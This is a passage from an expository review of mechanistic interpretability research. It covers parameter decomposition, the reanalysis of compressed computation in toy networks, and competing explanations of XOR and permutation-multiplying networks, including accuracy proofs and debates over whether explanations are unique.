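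Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a small language model with 67 million parameters. Of 9,972 subcomponents in use, the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. Its prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84 under random masks and to 2.94 when only subcomponents with some causal importance remained. Under adversarial search, the divergence from the original predictions rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 25 after 160, compared with 67 when the researchers set all the weight matrices to zero. They argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but the decomposition meets their definition of mechanistic faithfulness only approximately, and only against short searches.

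### Three directions in a plane

All three methods assume that a network's mechanisms add up to its weights. One of APD's developers has questioned this with a small example. A network stores three sparse features in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to one another:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

A weight matrix then multiplies every vector by 5. The sparse-feature account suggests three components of the form 5vᵢvᵢᵀ, each of which reads one feature and writes it back five times as strong. The table shows the sums of their entries.

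| Matrix | Top left | Top right and bottom left | Bottom right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5v₁v₁ᵀ | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5v₂v₂ᵀ | 1.25 | −2.17 | 3.75 |
| 5v₃v₃ᵀ | 1.25 | 2.17 | 3.75 |
| Sum | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Original | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The components add up to 7.5 times the identity instead of 5 times. Multiplying each by 2/3 corrects the sum but reduces each component's strength to 3.33. When feature 1 is active, its own component supplies 3.33 of the required 5, and the other two together supply the remaining 1.67. The network would need all three components whenever any feature was active, which is a longer description than the original rank-2 matrix.

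Choosing other directions does not help. A component that handles only feature 1 would need a direction perpendicular to both v₂ and v₃, and the only such vector in the plane is zero.

Defenders of parameter decomposition reply that the matrix is a single component, and the developer who raised the problem agrees. The three directions add up to zero, so v₁ = −(v₂ + v₃), and any matrix that multiplies v₂ and v₃ by 5 must also multiply v₁ by 5. No edit to the weights can therefore remove feature 1 without also changing how the matrix handles features 2 and 3. Treating the matrix as one component also keeps its description short. A plane could hold 100 million feature directions, but a list of 100 million components would be far longer than the four numbers in the matrix.

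This reply separates the features in a layer from the mechanisms in its weights. The layer can carry three sparse features in a plane even if the next matrix acts the same way on every direction in that plane. In the network with animals and attributes, a matrix that only passed the fifty dimensions along would be one component, while the circuits that read animals or attributes from its output could be separate components. So a correct list of one matrix's components doesn't necessarily provide a dictionary for the activations that pass through it.

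But the reply does not establish that mechanisms add up. It uses a broader sense of mechanistic faithfulness, which requires every removal in the description to correspond to some change in the original weights. For mechanisms A, B and C, one set of weights must keep all three, another only A and B, another only A, and so on. APD, SPD and VPD also require the weights for A, B and C together to equal the sum of the weights for each alone.

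A contrived network with one weight, w, multiplies its input x by w twice. When w is 5, the output is 25x. Suppose mechanism A accounts for 9x of that output and mechanism B for 16x. Setting w to 3 leaves only A, and setting it to 4 leaves only B. Changing the weight can therefore remove either mechanism, but the values that isolate A and B add up to 7, not the original 5.

It is an open question whether trained networks meet the stronger demand. In the discussion of *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, one developer says that observations from several areas of research had suggested that weights combine linearly. They also do so in some hand-built designs for running many circuits in superposition, and in the ReLU output model. The developer who raised the 120-degree example considers the ReLU output model too easy a test, because each entry of W belongs to just one feature.

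ReLU neurons that several inputs share are a harder case, because removing one input changes how much the others must contribute before the neuron activates. The compressed-computation network looked like a trained example of such sharing, so it mattered whether its neurons actually worked this way.

### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

The evidence for sharing was the network's low error. A simple solution would give 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignore the rest. When an ignored function's input is active, the average error is 1/6, because the input is positive half the time and the average of x² is 1/3. Half of the functions are ignored, so the average error across all of them is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06 and handled all 100 functions about equally well. Braun and colleagues nevertheless suspected that what the network was doing might differ from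 computation in superposition, because its solution seemed to depend less than expected on how sparse the inputs were.

Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the neurons had another job. The 100 random directions that carried the inputs were not quite perpendicular, so the residual connection returned each input slightly mixed with the others. To produce the correct final output, the neurons had to supply

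yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

where M is the matrix that corrects the mixing. Bhagat and colleagues built a simpler network with this target and no residual connection, so they could change M while keeping the ReLU task the same.

With M set to zero, networks trained on sparse inputs no longer beat the simple solution. As the researchers made M larger, the lowest achievable loss fell almost in proportion at first, then rose. A random M gave qualitatively the same result as the original embedding, and a random symmetric M almost reproduced the original numbers.

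Adding M to the task can reduce the error because it gives the network a reason to prefer some directions over others. The neurons can carry only 50 independent directions, and the ReLU part of the task gives no such reason. M's entries are only about 0.03 in size, but in some directions their combined effect is about as large as the ReLU's average slope of ½, so a network can concentrate on the directions that matter most for the output. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50 dimensions where M has positive eigenvalues, which fits this explanation, but they had not worked out the full mechanism.

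Another possible defence of the original interpretation was Braun and colleagues' suggestion that the residual connection helped the network to learn but did not cause the lower loss. Bhagat and colleagues tested this by training a network with mixing and then continuing its training without mixing. If mixing had only helped the network find a way to share neurons, the loss should have stayed low. Instead, it immediately rose to the level of the simple solution or higher.

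Bhagat and colleagues also explained the puzzling relation to sparsity. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained on. When Bhagat and colleagues tested the networks at other sparsities too, they found two kinds of solution. Networks trained with each input active up to about 5% of the time spread their computation over all the functions. Those trained with each input active at least 20% of the time used one neuron for each of about half the functions and approximated the rest with a rough constant.

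The researchers tested their understanding of each solution by building networks by hand. For the frequently active inputs, a hand-built network that computed 50 functions exactly and used a constant for the others matched or beat the trained networks. For the rarely active inputs, weights calculated from M beat the simple solution over a limited range, but by less than the trained weights did, and their pattern looked different from that of the trained weights. The researchers took this as a sign that their account of the sparse solution was incomplete.

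Parameter decomposition had not exposed the problem because APD and SPD split only the weights into and out of the neurons, while the mixing came from the fixed embedding. The 100 parts they found described how the neurons responded to their inputs, but were compatible with a mistaken explanation of why the network performed so well. One of SPD's developers accepted that the network was a worse test than they had hoped.

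### Changing the loss

In the discussion of the reanalysis, a commenter suggested a loss that penalizes large errors more heavily. Computation in superposition tends to produce many small errors, because functions that share neurons interfere with one another. Thirty errors of 0.1 add up to 0.3 when squared but only 0.003 when raised to the fourth power, while a single error of 1 counts as 1 either way. Under a fourth-power loss, ignoring a function is therefore much worse than adding slight interference to many outputs, which is almost harmless.

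Researchers tried this in 2026 with 100 inputs, 50 neurons and no residual connection, so M was zero. Under the usual squared loss, the network learned half of the functions and not the others. Under the fourth-power loss, it learned all 100 about equally well. The standard deviation of the error across functions was 3% of its mean, compared with almost 100% under the squared loss. The network reached the same kind of solution with every exponent above 2 that they tried, and also when they restored the random embedding but not the residual connection.

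The weights encoded each input in a set of five to seven neurons, which the researchers called its codeword. The input's connections to these neurons were large and positive, averaging 0.34. Its connections to the remaining neurons averaged −0.02, and the ReLU removed their effect when only that input was positive. Each neuron belonged to about a dozen codewords. The output weights were close to a scaled version of the input weights' pseudoinverse, the matrix that best undoes them. The network also made all its outputs somewhat too small, which limited interference with the functions that should output zero.

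To check that the codewords identified the inputs, the researchers moved the activations produced by one input to the neurons in another input's codeword. The network's largest output then switched to the other input for every pair with codewords of equal length.

They also rebuilt the network from the codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output weights. For comparison, they replaced the trained codewords with invented ones. In the table, a regular code gives every input the same number of neurons and every neuron the same number of inputs. All the rebuilt networks use a pseudoinverse for the output weights.

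| Input weights | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
| --- | --- |
| Random code, three numbers | 1.90 |
| Regular code, three numbers | 1.67 |
| Random code with overlaps reduced, three numbers | 1.36 |
| Trained codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Regular code with overlaps reduced, three numbers | 1.12 |
| Trained codewords, every input weight fitted separately | 1.05 |

An invented code could do as well as the trained one if its codewords overlapped little, so performance depends heavily on low overlap and hardly at all on which neurons are chosen. A gap of 12% to 13% remains, so the three numbers leave something out. The researchers could explain part of the gap, because neurons that belonged to more codewords had smaller weights. But weights also varied in codes where every neuron belonged to the same number of codewords, and nobody knows why.

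The code resembles one that Hänni, Mendel and colleagues had already proposed in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024). They designed a layer that computes, with a small error, whether both features in each pair are active. The match is only approximate because their task used true-or-false values and the trained network used continuous ones.

A hand-built network can also show that a proposed mechanism is incomplete. *Computation in Superposition* describes a network built to recognise valid pairs of first and last names, and a trained network that only partly used the same mechanism. A similar loss would not have been enough to show that the two networks worked the same way. The evidence is stronger for the fourth-power network because the researchers read the code from its trained weights and then changed its output by moving activations between codewords.

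People changed their minds about compressed computation because of experiments that could have gone the other way. The advantage might have survived without mixing, and the fourth-power loss might have produced the simple solution again. The decompositions, by contrast, had fitted both the original interpretation and the revised one. The fourth-power network has neurons shared by many functions and a largely known mechanism, so it can test parameter decomposition as the original network was meant to. The researchers planned to run this test next. A successful method should recover a part for each codeword in the input weights, and the result for the output weights would help settle whether SPD was right to treat such a matrix as one component.

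## Whether there is one right answer

The original account of compressed computation failed a test, but several accounts of the same network may pass every test researchers apply. If the network is small enough, they can check this by listing every candidate account and counting those that pass.

### Counting every explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks to compute logic functions. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They counted an explanation as complete if it gave an algorithm made of logic gates, matched each gate to particular neurons, and specified which activations count as 0 and which as 1.

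The researchers searched for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they cut out parts of the network and kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly when run alone. They then labeled each remaining neuron with every logic gate that fit its activations. In the algorithm-first search, they started from a logic formula for XOR and looked for neurons that behaved like the formula's intermediate steps. To test a match, they patched the neurons' activations from one input into a run on another, and made the same swap in the formula. A match was perfect if the network and the formula then gave the same output for every pair of inputs.

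In one network, the circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 labellings each, or more than 45,000 explanations. The algorithm-first search covered only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches between formulas and neurons, including some for each.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four functions. Adding noise to the training inputs roughly halved the number of circuits but increased the number of labellings per circuit about sevenfold. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger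 network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

These totals depend partly on what counts as a different explanation. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In some of them, one neuron in the first layer represents "not both inputs are true" and another represents "neither input is true". A neuron in the second layer could then be the OR of those two or a copy of the first. These options differ only when the second statement is true and the first is false, which can't happen. If we count interpretations as the same when they assign the same values to the neurons on all four possible inputs, the 24 reduce to six.

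The remaining six differ in the threshold that separates 0 from 1. The same second-layer neuron has three levels of activation: lowest when both inputs are true, higher when neither is, and highest when exactly one is. With a low threshold it represents "not both", and with a high one "exactly one". The other hidden neurons in this circuit also have three levels, so a description that allowed three values would not require choosing a threshold.

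That would leave this circuit with one labelling, but the same network contains 58 other perfect circuits. These may be compatible, because although each can compute XOR alone, the full network runs all of its neurons together and may rely on several overlapping circuits. The ambiguity found by the algorithm-first search is harder to dismiss, because either of two neurons in this network could represent "at least one input is true" and pass every swap test. There are probably far fewer incompatible explanations than the totals suggest, but the tests still don't narrow them to one.

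### Two accounts of networks that multiply permutations

In another case, two research teams published different explanations of networks with the same architecture and task. The task comes from group theory. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the six ways of rearranging three items. Multiplying two of these rearrangements, or permutations, means carrying out the second and then the first. For example, if x swaps items 1 and 2, and y swaps items 2 and 3, then the product xy sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1.

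The researchers mostly used the 120 permutations of five items. The network receives two permutations, x and y, and gives each possible answer z a score:

score(z) = bias(z) + Σ uₙ(z) ReLU(lₙ(x) + rₙ(y))

Each hidden neuron adds one number for x to one for y, applies the ReLU, and multiplies the result by an output weight for each answer. An answer's score is the sum of these products over all the hidden neurons, and the network chooses the answer with the highest score.

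*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained these networks through representations. A representation assigns each permutation a matrix so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to multiplying the permutations. For three items, the matrices can be the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle, because each permutation of its corners is one of these movements. On this account, the input weights contain the matrices of x and y, and the hidden layer multiplies them. The output weights multiply the result by the inverse of each answer's matrix and add up the diagonal entries, a sum called the trace. In the triangle example, the trace is 2 for the correct answer and 0 or −1 for the others.

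This extends the explanation of modular addition, where the matrices are rotations of a circle and the trace is twice the score an answer gets from one circle.

For permutations of five items, Chughtai and colleagues found that the traces of two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. One representation has a single dimension and records whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other has four dimensions. Together their matrices have 1 + 16 = 17 entries, and the network's embedding matrices had rank 17 out of a possible 120.

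In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained the same kind of network and found no evidence that it multiplied matrices, except in the one-dimensional even-or-odd case. They explained the network's computation through cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the permutations that leave item 1 in place. Multiplying everything in a subgroup by one fixed permutation gives a coset, such as all the permutations that send 1 to 2.

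Stander and colleagues found that nearly every neuron's input numbers were almost constant within the cosets of some subgroup. The numbers for x and y cancel when the product of x and y belongs to a particular coset, so if the neuron is active, the product is not in that coset. Enough neurons together rule out every answer but one. When they removed the neurons that didn't follow this pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks.

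The output weights also supported the coset interpretation. Neurons that responded to the same coset had output weights with an average correlation of 0.81. Neurons for different cosets of related subgroups often used the same representation, but their output weights were nearly uncorrelated. Stander and colleagues argue that the network's scores resemble traces only because the network in effect counts how many cosets the product and each answer share.

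### Nine neurons that fit both accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed. The matrices of a representation rearrange a small set of vectors, just as the triangle's movements rearrange its corners. In many trained networks, the weights came from such a set.

The triangle version needs nine neurons. Projecting the three corners onto one direction gives each a number, here t(1) = 1, t(2) = 0 and t(3) = −1. There is one neuron for each item j and each place i to which the product might send it:

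ReLU(t(x⁻¹(i)) − t(y(j)))

Here y(j) is the place to which y sends item j, and x⁻¹(i) is the place from which x sends something to i. If the product sends j to i, these are the same place, so the difference is zero. The neuron's output weight is −1 for answers that send j to i and ½ for all others. For the x and y above, the activations are:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
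| Sent to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sent to 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Sent to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct answer sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and the neurons for those three moves are all inactive. Three other neurons are also inactive because their differences are negative, so an inactive neuron does not confirm a move, but an active one rules a move out. The correct answer scores 2, half of the total activation. Each wrong answer includes at least one ruled-out move, and the best of them scores 0.5.

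The weights of these nine neurons have both properties that the earlier groups reported. Their input numbers are combinations of matrix entries and are constant within cosets. No neuron multiplies matrices, yet the scores correlate with the traces at 0.89 across all inputs. A close match between scores and traces was therefore weak evidence for matrix multiplication.

| Account | A neuron's input numbers | Work of the hidden layer | Output weights |
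| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Representations | Combinations of one representation's matrix entries | Multiplies the two matrices | Combinations of matrix entries for each answer |
| Cosets | Constant within a subgroup's cosets | Rules out cosets | Lower for answers in the neuron's coset |
| Unified | Corners of one shape, projected onto a shared direction | Compares every pair of corners | Determined by the same pair of corners |

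Both earlier accounts were incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the ReLUs would multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues did not specify which numbers the cosets should have. If the three corners had the numbers 1, 1 and −2, the input numbers would still be constant within cosets, but the nine neurons would score the correct answer and one wrong answer equally.

Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input numbers fit the unified description exactly when they have both earlier properties. Their description adds the relations between input and output weights and between different neurons. It also explains why the networks studied by Chughtai and colleagues learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The smallest suitable shape has five corners for the common representation and ten for the rare one. With one neuron for every pair of corners,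 the common representation needs 25 neurons and the rare one needs 100.

### Measuring an explanation with a proof

Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by changing parts of the network and checking whether its behaviour changed as they expected. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group of integers modulo 53 has no subgroups except the trivial one and the whole group, so those networks can't use the coset method.

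| Change | Accuracy, five-item permutations | Accuracy, addition with remainder 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The last change, replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, also lowered the loss in both kinds of network. Stander and colleagues had taken this as evidence for cosets because the representation account did not predict it. But a ReLU equals half its input plus half the input's absolute value. In the unified account, the first halves sum to zero across neurons, so using the absolute value only doubles the useful part of each activation. These interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results support it only weakly.

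Wu and colleagues instead turned each explanation into a proof about accuracy. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a percentage of inputs that the network is certain to answer correctly. The program must never overstate this percentage, even if the explanation is wrong. Testing all 14,400 pairs of five-item permutations gives the exact accuracy without any explanation. A useful explanation should allow a faster program to guarantee almost as high a percentage.

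The program builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates its margin, the gap between the correct score and the best wrong one. In the triangle network, the margin is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The symmetry of the nine neurons makes the margin the same for all 36 pairs of permutations, so the program needs to check only one pair. It then compares the ideal weights with the real ones to bound how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal scores. If the largest possible errors in the correct score and any wrong score add up to less than 1.5, the real network must choose the correct answer.

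Wu and colleagues applied this method to 100 networks trained on five-item permutations. The program took an average of 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. For a group with |G| elements, the running time grows with |G|² instead of |G|³, so the speedup should increase for larger groups.

The unified explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and gave no guarantee for about half. Among the failures, Wu and colleagues found 45 networks that did not fit their explanation, either because the projection direction varied between neurons or because some pairs of corners had no neuron. Without those 45, the average guarantee was 91.7%. All 100 networks had the two properties from the earlier accounts, so measuring only those properties would not have revealed that some networks worked differently.

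A program based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, that doesn't refute the account, because they had to fill its gaps with worst-case assumptions and a better program might need weaker ones. A high guarantee is stronger evidence, because the program compares the explanation with the network's weights and not just its outputs. But it doesn't show that the explanation is unique. Describing the same nine neurons in terms of matrices or cosets would lead to the same ideal network and the same guarantee.

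### A true decomposition or a useful one

These results can be read in two ways. Realists about decompositions hold that a trained network has one true mechanism, and that several explanations pass only because the tests are too weak. The permutation networks support this view. Both earlier groups had found real regularities in the weights, and closer inspection revealed one mechanism that explained both sets of findings in about half of the networks.

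A realist would respond to the XOR results by asking for stricter tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a detailed one. Under this theory, an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving any part out. A small circuit would no longer pass just because it computes XOR. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough. In their experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and they see little reason to reject a completely different explanation because it has one extra node.

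Pluralists hold that the right decomposition depends on what someone wants to explain. Philosophers of science often accept several explanations of one phenomenon because each serves a different purpose or works at a different level of detail. Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose and the level of detail the same, so their XOR counts are not direct evidence for pluralism. But they do raise the possibility that no test will ever leave just one account, and give the example of classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian terms. In their view, the two versions posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

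Pragmatic pluralists accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues apply this standard to the dispute over interventions that work by switching on a normally dormant pathway. Defenders of one such method replied that its results were still useful for prediction and control. Their defence holds if the goal is to control the network, but not if it is to monitor the pathway the network normally uses.

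*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that interpretability research raises questions about explanation and representation that philosophers can help clarify, but does not claim that philosophy already has the answers. The toy networks suggest that each reading fits some cases. An intervention can distinguish the tag network from the object network, so which one uses whole objects is a question of fact, whatever the researcher's purpose. The same intervention did not settle whether the tag network represents colour as one signed variable or two. If those two descriptions agree on every intervention, there is no further fact for a realist to discover, and researchers can use whichever is more convenient.

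### Unfaithful or only complicated

Critics of sparse descriptions often combine two complaints that Olah separates. The first is that a description is unfaithful, meaning that it includes steps the network does not take, like the datapoint feature that his transcoder added to an absolute-value layer. The second is that a description can capture the right mechanism but be needlessly complicated, for example by approximating a smooth curve with many separate features. Olah considers unfaithfulness the more serious problem, because complexity mainly makes the network harder to understand, and researchers could still learn true things from a faithful but complicated description.

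This allows several decompositions to be acceptable without being equally good. In the permutation networks, describing the hidden layer as multiplying matrices would be unfaithful if its neurons only compare corners. A list of all nine comparisons would be faithful, but longer than one formula with a shared set of corners.

Olah notes that faithfulness is probably a matter of degree and that many complaints involve both length and unfaithfulness. For example, a description of the curve that uses many local features seems merely long, but it also implies that someone could remove one feature and leave the rest of the curve unchanged. If the layer rotates the whole curve with a single matrix, the curve has no separate parts, so the description is also unfaithful.

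Shi and colleagues say features are in superposition only if their directions overlap and a given type of decoder can recover their values to a stated accuracy. Suppose a layer stores two sparse features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU decoder can recover both almost perfectly, but the best linear decoder explains only half the variance of each. The number of recoverable features therefore depends on the decoder, although for any particular decoder it is a fact about the layer.

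Shi and colleagues also rank claims about features on a six-level scale, from the presence of a feature in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, but a claim near the top requires an intervention. With this scale, researchers can ask which claims about a decomposition the evidence supports, which is more specific than asking whether the decomposition is right. The first two accounts of the permutation networks had strong evidence for patterns in individual neurons' weights, but much weaker evidence for how the neurons worked together to produce an answer.
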